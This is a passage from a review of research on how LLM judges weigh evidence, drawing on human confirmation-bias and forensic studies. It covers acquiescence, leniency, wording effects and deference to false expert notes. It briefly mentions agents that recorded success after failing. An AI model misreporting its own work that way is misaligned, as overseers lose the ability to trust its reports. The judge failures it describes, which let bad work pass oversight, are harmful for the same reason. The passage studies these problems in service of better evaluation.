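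Bond and colleagues gave 150 people similar tables online and varied which hypothesis the known figure belonged to. Choices departed from an even spread when the figure was in the first column (p = 0.024), but not when it was in the second (p = 0.51). The effect may therefore reflect the layout of the table rather than something basic about human inference.

The defence depends on the 50% guess, which is reasonable for an imaginary island and poor for many real cases. In the 1981 experiment, the two islands' figures for the first pot were within six points of each other, so a high figure for one island was no reason to favour it. Tidy logs are similar. If they follow 95% of successful migrations and 80% of failed ones, a judge that knew the first figure but assumed 50% for the second would put the probability of success at 66% instead of 54%. The judge's arithmetic would be correct, but it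 could have found out what failed runs look like, unlike a participant who couldn't see through an opaque sticker.

### When one-sided search misleads

A judge that looks only for supporting evidence can compensate, for example by noticing how hard that evidence was to find or by reacting strongly to the slightest evidence against the claim. McKenzie therefore argues that the danger comes from combining certain ways of searching for evidence with certain ways of evaluating it, and describes three such combinations that Klayman identified in 1995.

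When people test a hypothesis by asking questions to which it predicts a yes, they may get a yes even if the hypothesis is false, because the people answering tend to say yes anyway. Interviewers apparently don't allow for this. A judge that asked an agent whether it had finished the job would have the same problem, since Advani's agents often recorded success after failing.

People also respond more to the presence of something than to its absence. Someone running a positive test looks for a feature they expect to find if the hypothesis is true, so the result that confirms the hypothesis is also the more striking one. A judge with this weakness would be more impressed by a line reporting 200 copied rows than worried that no line reports a final check.

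The remaining combination needs some arithmetic. People like questions whose answer is nearly certain if their hypothesis is true, but they treat a confirming answer and a disconfirming one as more equal in weight than they are. McKenzie illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos. Of the Gloms, 10% wear hula hoops, and of the Fizos, 50% do. Someone who suspects that a creature is a Glom asks whether it wears one, and expects a no:

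P(Glom | no) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

P(Glom | yes) = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

A "no" is weak evidence that someone is a Glom because half of all Fizos would also say no, but a "yes" is strong evidence that they are a Fizo because Gloms rarely say yes. When Slowiaczek and colleagues gave people similar figures in 1992, the average estimate of the probability that someone was a Glom was 0.62 after a "no" and 0.27 after a "yes". The first estimate was almost right, but the second was much too high because people badly underrated the disconfirming answer.

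The overall effect of a single question is small. The answer is no 70% of the time and yes 30%, so correct beliefs would still average 0.50, as they did before the question. The reported beliefs average 0.515, so merely asking the question makes people 1.5 percentage points more confident, on average, that they have met a Glom. As with the two answers, one result from the migration log is stronger evidence than the other: an untidy log tells against the claim more than a tidy log supports it. A judge that gave tidiness and untidiness similar weight would do little harm by passing tidy logs, but it would be much too lenient with untidy ones.

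### Doubting unwelcome evidence

People also tend to be more sceptical of evidence against a view they favour than of evidence for it. Psychologists call this biased assimilation and usually trace it to a 1979 paper by Lord, Ross and Lepper. It may protect false beliefs, but McKenzie points out, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did, that it can be reasonable for prior beliefs to affect how good a piece of evidence seems. Someone who hears that the Earth is shaped like a cone should doubt the speaker. Prior beliefs can also reasonably guide how people interpret ambiguous evidence. If a good friend doesn't return a smile from across the room, the friend probably didn't see it.

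In the migration case, the right row count brings the probability of success to 96%. Suppose an automated monitor then reports a failure. Whatever the row count, the monitor reports failure after 90% of failed migrations and 5% of successful ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure is now (0.04 × 0.90) ÷ (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05), or 43%. The judge is right to think the report is probably a false alarm, but it should still lower its confidence in success from 96% to 57% rather than ignore the report.

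The judge also needs good grounds for its initial confidence. If its only evidence was the agent's message, and agents send the same message after failures, it should have started with a probability of failure near 50%. The monitor's report would then raise that probability to about 95%, and dismissing the report as a false alarm would clearly be wrong. In everyday disputes nobody has these numbers, so, as McKenzie concludes, it is hard to say whether people reject unwelcome evidence too readily. Researchers who build the system under investigation can say more, because they know the truth and how much weight each piece of evidence deserved.

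### Agents that found the evidence and missed the cause

Several recent experiments with language models have this advantage. In all of them, the models were investigating a problem or forming an impression, not grading someone's finished work. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to two premises of the suspicion: that the evidence a judge looks for would often appear even if the claim were false, and that the judge does not allow for this. They provide much less information about whether presenting a claim along with the case changes the judge's verdict.

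In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) simulated organisms with 20 genes and broke each organism in one place, for example by locking a gene at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and see how three measurable traits responded. It then committed to a diagnosis before proposing a repair. Seven models each worked on 60 organisms.

Every model was better at repair than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet only 35%. A repair can work even when the diagnosis is wrong, because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without removing it. Anyone who checked these two models' diagnoses by seeing whether the repair worked would have accepted every wrong one.

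In 43 organisms, at least one other fault would have produced the same initial symptoms, and an available experiment could distinguish it from the true one. Of the experiments that agents chose there, 24.1% could separate the true fault from such a rival, compared with 19.2% for random choice, so roughly three-quarters could not help them decide between the two. This is a harsh standard, since the agents did not know which fault was the true one. But in 91% of sessions they ran at least one discriminating experiment before giving a diagnosis, typically followed by 16 more, and accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30.

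One agent suspected a fault in gene G008 and tested for it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would. The agent ran 14 more experiments, blamed G008, and then repaired the organism.

To find out what was going wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models short questions based on real sessions. Some questions named two possible faults and gave both the reading each predicted and the reading observed. Six of the seven models almost always answered these correctly. They did equally well when told that one of the faults was their current hypothesis, keeping or dropping it as the evidence required. The seventh model, DeepSeek V3, mostly erred by dropping hypotheses that the evidence supported. This part of the study is the most like judging a claim, and its results count against the idea that naming a hypothesis is enough to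 make a model accept it.

The models could also find the decisive result in a full log, with 88–100% accuracy, when they had both faults' predictions for every experiment. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%, and guessing between the two faults would get 50%. The models struggled to work out what they would have seen if the other explanation were true. Similarly, according to Doherty and colleagues, people choose good questions when they can see how likely each answer is under both hypotheses, but poor ones when they have to look for the missing figures themselves.

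Missing knowledge, one of the rival explanations of judges' errors, explains a good deal of this, so not all of it should be called pseudodiagnosticity. Predicting a reading meant inferring an unknown gene network from a couple of dozen experiments, so the models may have tried to consider the alternative and failed. But missing knowledge does not explain how they handled results that could not distinguish between two faults. In these cases the question gave both faults' predictions, which were practically the same, and warned of noise, yet the models recognised that the result could not settle the question only 30–53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the reading. This supports the premise that judges fail to discount undiagnostic evidence, although the error did not reliably favour the current hypothesis, and some models abandoned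 theirs over such a result.

### Committing while a rival still fits

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested when a model treats the evidence as sufficient. They turned 1,050 published medical cases into sequences of findings, each with ten candidate diagnoses. After each finding, the model could commit to a diagnosis or wait. Three other AI models had independently marked the point where the findings first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the benchmark kept only cases where all three agreed. People checked only some of these points.

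A model that commits before this point accepts a diagnosis that fits the findings while at least one other still fits. Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases and was about as accurate as picking among the ten diagnoses at random. DeepSeek-V4-Flash committed early in 24.6% of cases. Letting models reason at length before answering made the problem worse. All seven that Feng and colleagues tested this way committed early in at least 94% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73% to 37%.

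The main problem was that models answered too early, not that they lacked medical knowledge. In runs that were still going when the evidence became sufficient, models gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. Blocking early answers raised accuracy on the affected cases by 30 to 48 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, however, never answered in 60% of cases.

Two controls help separate a response to evidence from instability. In one, the experimenters inserted either a repeat of an earlier finding or some irrelevant text. Neither added any information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons, so small changes in verdict need careful interpretation in this and any other experiment on judges. In the other control, the experimenters inserted a finding that pointed either weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis, keeping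 its type and format constant. The strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points. While the case is still open, a model should give more weight to stronger evidence, even if that evidence is misleading. But the strong version also moved models towards the wrong diagnosis when it arrived after other findings had ruled that diagnosis out.

### More evidence, or better evidence?

Models can misjudge evidence even when they don't have to search for it or decide when to stop. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave nine models and 100 people statements about two communities. The statements described 18 good and 8 bad actions by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad by members of the other, so the proportions were identical. When asked to pick a teammate, people chose the smaller community 46% of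 the time and models only 15%. The gap was narrower when they chose between two companies to invest in, at 40% for people and 31% for models.

The models seem to have responded to the amount of favourable evidence. When both communities had the same number of statements, the four models in the follow-up tests chose between them much more evenly, and usually preferred the one with the better record if the records differed. When the larger community had a slightly worse record, the models still chose the smaller community only 22–35% of the time.

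This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks. Someone who began with no idea how well either community behaved should expect 67.9% good behaviour from the larger and 66.7% from the smaller, because the longer record is stronger evidence. The larger community was therefore a defensible choice in the original task. In the version where its record was worse, it was worse by less than three percentage points. Still, a judge that counts favourable signs will overrate long logs, because they contain more signs of every kind, including unfavourable ones.

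Another of Mai and colleagues' tasks gives more support to the suspicion that judges check only for consistency. Participants read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a burst of emails before a promotion decision, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. People averaged 4.34 and models 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24, which rose only to 6.98 when the text included direct proof of a connection and fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against one. Its ratings evidently varied with the quality of the evidence, but it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as proof. An average of 6.24 is hard to defend for a story that is only suggestive, even if the right answer may not be exactly 4.

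An older experiment shows how this kind of judgement can lead a model to neglect information it has been given. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked models how likely it was that a professor, described to them and drawn at random from a group of 100, was a computer scientist. In one version 75 of the group were computer scientists, and in the other 25 were. For any given description, the odds should have been nine times higher in the first version. With a bland description, GPT-4o answered 75% and 25%, which is the correct difference. With a description that fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, it answered 78% and 74%, so the make-up of the group hardly affected its answers. Other leading models of the time gave similar results. Yet they were able to apply Bayes' rule, and changing one word of the request, from "indicate"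 the probability to "compute" it, could be enough to make them do so.

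## How question wording and a leaning towards yes shift verdicts

A claim usually reaches a judge as a question, such as whether a migration succeeded. Asking whether the migration failed changes the claim but not the evidence in the log and database. If the wording affects the verdict, judges should give incompatible answers to the two questions. Capable judges rarely do this, and when they do, they often answer no to both. Judges can also pass bad work whichever way the question is asked, a more serious mistake that reversing the question can't expose.

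### Agreeing with the question and accepting the answer

An acquiescent judge tends to say yes to whatever the question asserts. A lenient judge accepts the item in front of it more often than it should. Anyone who only asks "Is it true?" can't tell them apart, because a yes both agrees with the question and accepts the answer. Asking "Is it untrue?" separates them. Suppose five judges each assess 100 answers, half of them true:

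| Judge | Yes to "Is it true?" | Yes to "Is it untrue?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Acquiescent | 70% | 70% | 140% |
| Leans towards no | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Lenient | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Severe | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The acquiescent judge says yes 140 times across 100 pairs of questions, so it must contradict itself on at least 40 answers. The lenient judge passes at least 20 false answers but may never contradict itself, so a low contradiction rate is no evidence against leniency.

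A judge that only checks whether the evidence is consistent with a claim could seem either acquiescent or lenient, depending on which claim it tries to confirm. It will seem acquiescent if it looks for whatever the question asks about, and lenient if it always looks for signs that the answer is right.

### Asking the question both ways

Hwang and colleagues asked 14 judges positive and negative forms of the same question. The judges assessed whether an answer was truthful, a text was toxic, a sentence was grammatical, or a response gave real help towards a prohibited goal. The last task tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It had 300 items, and the other tasks had 1,000 each. Every judge had to reason step by step before answering.

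Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of items and GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge, on 5.7%. Random variation explains little of this, because GPT-5-mini's verdicts differed on only 0.8% of items when it answered the same question three times. Some small models contradicted themselves far more often, with Qwen 2.5 3B at 60% and Llama 3.2 1B at 66%. Both rates are above the 50% expected from random answers, which would happen if a judge often overlooked the "not".

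A contradiction can consist of two yeses or two noes. The contradiction rate is the sum of the two shares. Hwang and colleagues' acquiescence score, which is how far the overall share of yeses lies above 50%, is half the difference between them. The two figures together give the split. The acquiescence score weights tasks by their number of items, so the contradiction rates below do the same and differ slightly from the averages above:

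| Judge | Contradictions | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.2% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58.8% | 11.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.4% | 31.9% | 31.5% |

All four Llama models leaned towards yes, all four OpenAI models leaned towards no, and the Qwen models were divided. In almost four in five of GPT-5's contradictions, it answered no to both questions, whereas a judge that simply tended to say yes would answer yes to both in nearly all of its contradictions. Answering no to both also counts against the idea that judges look for whatever the question names, since such a judge should usually find it. A leaning towards yes may describe some families of models, but it can't explain how LLM judges behave in general.

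GPT-5's reasons give more support to the suspicion. One response described a video game that glorified violence against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes and listed the design elements that the response specified. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 again said yes, because the description was generic. In another case, about stealing from a charity, it said no to both questions, calling the response too vague the first time and too specific the second. In both cases GPT-5 picked out different features of the same text depending on the question, but it used them to support what the question asserted only in the video game case.

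In some cases, a judge may also be justified in answering no to both a description and its opposite. A mildly rude remark may be neither clearly toxic nor clearly non-toxic, so a judge with a high standard for both words would reject both. Hwang and colleagues told the jailbreak judge to be a "strict safety evaluator", which could encourage such answers.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that in English the five language models tested lean towards no, whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. This seems at first to contradict the finding about Llama models. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, and Braun cites an estimate that puts the effect at around 10%. To look for the same effect in the models, Braun asked questions about legal texts in several forms. A neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other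 forms asked whether the model agreed that a clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

Braun's own counts suggest otherwise. Braun compared the number of noes with the number of times the model had chosen the second option in the neutral form. This works for "Do you agree?", where a no means the second option, but not for "Do you disagree?", where a no means the first. Adding up the noes across both questions is safer. A consistent model would say no once to each pair, or 3,394 times across the 3,394 English items. GPT-4o said no 3,453 times, while the other four models did so between 2,374 and 2,712 times. Those four, two of them Llama models, therefore leaned towards yes, which made up 60–65% of their answers. GPT-4o was almost balanced, with a slight lean towards no. This agrees with what Hwang and colleagues found for the GPT and Llama families.

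The form of a question can matter a great deal even without a negation. When Braun offered two options, GPT-4o chose the first 63% of the time. When the question named only that option and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4o said yes 37% of the time. It is hard to say which form distorted the answers, because the neutral two-option question may have favoured whichever option came first.

Ordinary rewording also changes some verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked the same question in different words, such as whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Some of the contradictions between positive and negative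 questions may therefore come from the change in wording rather than the change in claim. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one question reversed the meaning of yes, which inflated disagreement for every judge.

### A contradiction without a change of mind

A judge might assess an answer the same way under both wordings but give one reply that doesn't match its assessment. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. A model internally represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and a simple formula applied to these numbers can often predict whether the answer under review is correct. Jang and colleagues fitted such a formula to the numbers from models answering "Is the proposed answer correct?" and then applied it to the numbers from the same models answering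 "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

Jang and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that the formula scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The formula scored 0.815 on the ordinary question and 0.650 on the negated one. They then compared each model's numbers for the same item under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which seemed to reflect how the model had to express its answer. With these directions removed, the formula scored 0.802 on the negated question, compared with 0.665 for the models' own verdicts. The models therefore still held information about correctness that their replies did not convey.

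When a model contradicted itself, the judgement that Jang and colleagues recovered tended to match its reply to the ordinary question. Negation apparently affected the reply more than the assessment. This is a good explanation for the very high contradiction rates of small models, but it fits GPT-5 less well. The models in this study were much smaller and gave verdicts without first writing out their reasoning, whereas GPT-5 wrote down conflicting reasons. In either case, the contradiction rate alone overstates how often a judge's assessment of the evidence depends on how the question is worded. Asking both forms of the question can still help find verdicts that need review.

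### Is the statement correct, or is the speaker?

The wording of a question can also change who seems to be making the claim. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, devised the Conversational Judgment Task to test this. The task uses 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In the factual version, the model had to say whether a statement was correct. Each statement presented one answer as the correct one, for example that "yes" was the correct answer to whether people really landed on the moon in 1969. In the conversational version, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 answered, and the model had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct.

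The paper reports accuracy, but the same results are easier to interpret as the percentage of cases in which each model said yes:

| Model | True statement | Correct speaker | False statement | Incorrect speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 | 75.1 | 19.7 | 32.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 | 75.4 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | 84.4 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 | 37.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 |
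| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 | 25.7 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

When a speaker made the claim, GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Gemma answered yes 11 to 19 percentage points more often, whether or not the speaker was right. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes slightly less often, and Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed. Average accuracy does not show the shift because models gained about as much accuracy on correct speakers as they lost on incorrect ones. GPT-4o mini averaged 70.2% on statements and 71.2% on speakers.

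Rabbani and colleagues call the shift towards yes sycophantic, meaning that the model agrees in order to please, but that is a strong word for some of these results. Half of the answers were true, so a balanced judge would say yes about half the time. Mistral said yes to 33% of statements and 48% of speakers, and its accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.0%. GPT-4o mini went from 40% to 54%. For these two models, the conversation mostly corrected a tendency to say no too often. Only Gemma went from nearly balanced, at 49%, to clearly lenient, at 60%.

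The two versions also differ slightly in meaning. "The correct answer to this question is X" could be false if X is true but incomplete, or if there is a better answer, while a speaker who says X would still be correct. A model that applied this distinction would rightly say yes more often to speakers, but this wouldn't explain why it also accepted more misconceptions. The experiment also doesn't separate acquiescence from leniency, which would require asking whether Speaker 2 was incorrect. In a follow-up, *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) again found that models judge the same claim differently when it comes from a speaker, and named the effect dialogic deference.

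In another stage of the original experiment, whenever a model answered correctly, Rabbani and colleagues told it that its answer was incorrect and asked it to reconsider. They gave no reason, and since they challenged only correct answers, accuracy could only fall. In both versions, all five models abandoned correct yeses more readily than correct noes, the opposite of what a general lean towards yes would predict. With statements, for example, Mistral abandoned 95% of its correct yeses and 27% of its correct noes.

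### Worked examples that teach a judge to say yes

Developers often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, each labelled with the verdict it should get. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of labels affects later verdicts. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared a model's answers to questions about short videos with reference answers, and it saw only text. The answers stayed exactly the same throughout, while the judge received different sets of four examples. Two people also assessed 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and another AI model settled their disagreements. The judge accepted the following shares:

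| Labels on the four examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| *Human consensus* | *56.5%* | *63.5%* |

Mostly-yes examples raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points above the human level, but mostly-no examples did not lower it. Most of the extra acceptances were mistakes. On NExT-QA, switching from mostly-no to mostly-yes examples raised the judge's wrong acceptances from 33 to 66 and cut its wrong rejections from 30 to 7. Its true-positive rate rose from 73% to 94%, while its true-negative rate fell from 62% to 24%.

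Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards yes, so yes labels reinforce the lean while no labels must first overcome it. But their figures give little support for this. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA and almost the same number on MSVD-QA. They did not record how close the judge came to giving the other verdict, which would have tested the explanation directly.

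The evidence for the one-sidedness is also thin. It comes from one judge model, one mostly-yes set and one mostly-no set, and the mostly-yes set also had a different mix of question types. When the prompt had a single example, the judge again accepted more answers with a yes label than with a no label, by 5 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size, and a prompt with only no labels might still make a judge too strict. Balanced labels did not make the judge reliable. With one balanced set, it accepted about as many NExT-QA answers as people did but disagreed with them on 82 of the 200.

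In this experiment, framing changed verdicts while the judged material stayed the same, but the examples made no claim about the answer under review. A judge that had only learned that yes is the usual reply would behave the same way.

### Judges that rarely reject

The rates of 94% and 24% resemble those in Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on 366 incorrect student programs, where most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The judges were told that the programs were wrong and had to assess only the feedback. Their prompt included a worked example with feedback labelled "valid". There was no version with an example labelled "invalid", so it is unclear how much the example contributed to these rates.

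The task was also difficult because a judge had to work out what the student intended, what the code did, and whether the proposed fix would help. Feedback can identify the right fault but recommend the wrong fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback, with a true-negative rate of 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of good feedback, the lowest share of any judge. A pass from Gemini was still stronger evidence that feedback was good than a pass from a typical judge, with a likelihood ratio of 1.80 compared with 1.28.

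*Judging the Judges* offers a way to separate leniency from inaccuracy. It supposes that a judge gives the right verdict on a share P of items because it tracks the truth, and on the rest says "correct" with probability L, whatever the truth is. This gives:

true-positive rate = P + (1 − P) × L

true-negative rate = P + (1 − P) × (1 − L)

The two rates add up to 1 + P. For a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, P is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, and L is 0.95. Such a judge behaves as if it answered according to the truth on about a fifth of items and said yes to 95% of the rest. The model describes the pattern of errors but does not explain it.

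On trivia questions with reference answers, *Judging the Judges* estimated a P of 0.87 and an L of 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the model leaned towards acceptance, but this seldom affected its verdicts. Llama 2 70B had a P of 0.66 and an L of 0.99. Leniency also depended on the type of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but 34% of those that were only partly specified, where the standard itself was vague.

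Some newer models also miss most bad items, and in at least one case this can't be because they tend to agree with claims. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied benchmarks made of sentence pairs, with one sentence in each pair labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable. In 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of the people asked had preferred the sentence labelled acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna had to choose the better sentence in each pair, so they had no claim to agree with. They matched the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9–20% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47%.

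The models tended to prefer the same sentences as the benchmark, but they had not seen its labels, so they were not deferring to them. When Tang and Qu showed them the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree, the models caught more of the doubtful pairs (28–40%) but also raised more false alarms. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 doubtful pairs. Still, stating the claim made the models more willing to reject it, which is not what we would expect from acquiescence or a habit of confirming claims. A low true-negative rate is not enough to show that a judge was trying to confirm anything.

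### Recovering the true score

Whatever its cause, leniency inflates the scores that judges produce. Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25%. It passes 96% of the correct outputs and, since it rejects only a quarter of the incorrect ones, 75% of those:

share passed = 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.672 + 0.225 = 0.897

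The model appears to be right 89.7% of the time. If the judge's two error rates are known, the calculation can run backwards. Let g be the share of outputs that are really correct, TPR the true-positive rate and TNR the true-negative rate. Then:

share passed = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in g gives:

g = (share passed − (1 − TNR)) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the figures above, g = (0.897 − 0.75) ÷ 0.21 = 0.70, which is the true score. The divisor is P from *Judging the Judges*, the share of items on which the judge's verdict depends on whether the output is correct. If P were zero, the judge would pass correct and incorrect outputs equally often and no correction would be possible.

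Because the divisor is small, a small error in the judge's estimated true-negative rate changes the corrected score a lot. If the true-negative rate were really 30%, the corrected score would be 76%, and if it were 20%, the score would be 61%. Dividing by such a small number also makes the sampling error almost five times larger. With 1,000 outputs, the observed 89.7% would have a margin of error of about 2 points, but the corrected 70% would have one of about 9, even if both of the judge's error rates were known exactly.

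The correction also fixes only the estimated average and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Of the outputs this judge passes, 75% are correct, so a developer who used it to filter training data would improve the data from 70% correct to 75%.

Better individual verdicts require a better judge or several judges. Jain and colleagues tried combining all 14 of theirs. Taking the majority verdict helped little because most judges accepted most of the bad feedback, and it rejected only 19.2% of that feedback. They then tried a minority veto, in which any four judges could reject an item. This rejected 30.9% of the bad feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. For each of the six feedback-writing models whose output people had checked, the veto estimated the share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. The veto was also less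 affected by missing verdicts, which were common because judges often failed to follow the required output format. But they needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

The judges miss the same errors, so the veto can't do much better, and adding judges gives little protection against those errors. If each of 14 judges independently caught a quarter of the bad feedback, at least four would catch a given item 48% of the time, and all 14 would miss fewer than 2% of items. The actual share that all 14 missed was more than a quarter.

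Their other method estimates the judges' error rates and the models' true scores together. Fourteen models wrote feedback and the same 14 judged it, which gives 196 pass rates. The formula for the share passed relates each rate to the writer's true score and the judge's two error rates, so there are 42 unknowns in all. The method searches for values that reproduce the observed pass rates. Pass rates alone can't determine these values, because accurate judges marking good feedback and lenient judges marking worse feedback can produce the same rates. Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points.

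Jain and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from human labels, with the heaviest weight on the judges' true-negative rates. The method matched the best veto when it had human labels for feedback from one model, and with labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The method relies on a judge's error rates staying the same whichever model wrote the feedback, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes.

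The test was also fairly easy. People had found that five of the six writers gave valid feedback 93–95% of the time, and the sixth 86.5%. Guessing that each writer matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression's error of 1.2 points is smaller, but the data include no writer as weak as the one in the 70% example, and leniency distorts the scores of weak writers most.

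## Verdicts, labels and consequences that arrive with the case

A question's wording can hint at an answer, but a judge may also learn outright what someone else concluded. The prompt may contain a reviewer's note, a warning from a cheaper screening model, or a label naming an answer's author. Forensic scientists studied this kind of influence long before anyone used language models as judges, because examiners often learn things about a suspect that should not affect their judgement.

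### Fingerprint examiners and their own past cases

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this error to mislead five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to an unannounced test within the next 12 months. A colleague then gave each of them two prints to compare and said they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. In fact, they were two prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experts, who did not know about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. The examiners were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

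One examiner called the prints a match again, three now said they definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain examiners would not change their opinions and had urged Dror not to waste his time.

The study tested only five people, and the misleading story was unusually strong. It also had no comparison group that re-examined old cases without such a story, so we can't tell how many examiners would have changed their minds anyway. A follow-up found a smaller effect. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements when researchers led them to believe the suspect had confessed or had a verified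 alibi.

Context can also make examiners more careful. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) describes an experiment in which some examiners saw another expert's conclusions before checking a comparison and others did not. Those who saw the conclusions were more reluctant to declare a match, and they gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong answers than the control group. Laypeople who did a similar task were more strongly affected than the experts.

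Even another fingerprint can act as context. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more inclined to call a crime-scene print usable when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

In earlier experiments on students, Dror's group found that an emotional story changed verdicts only when the fingerprints were unclear. If LLM judges worked the same way, a misleading note would have little effect on a judge that could settle the question by running a test.

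### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tried this with four agentic judges, each of which assessed about 980 completed tasks. The tasks came from five datasets and involved changing databases, organising files, researching questions on the web, working at a command line and fixing software bugs. Automatic checks supplied the ground truth.

Each judge assessed each task three times without a note, then three times with one. The note stated, without giving reasons, that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's majority verdict. The expert had supposedly found some requirements unmet if the judge had passed the run, or all of them met if the judge had failed it.

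| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

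The paper's headline figure, that a note overturns up to 40% of correct verdicts, is Opus's unweighted average across the five datasets. Results for a single model on a single dataset vary much more. Qwen reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on one set of database tasks, while Sonnet reversed 10 of 393 on software bugs. Sonnet had produced the bug fixes under review, which may have biased it in their favor.

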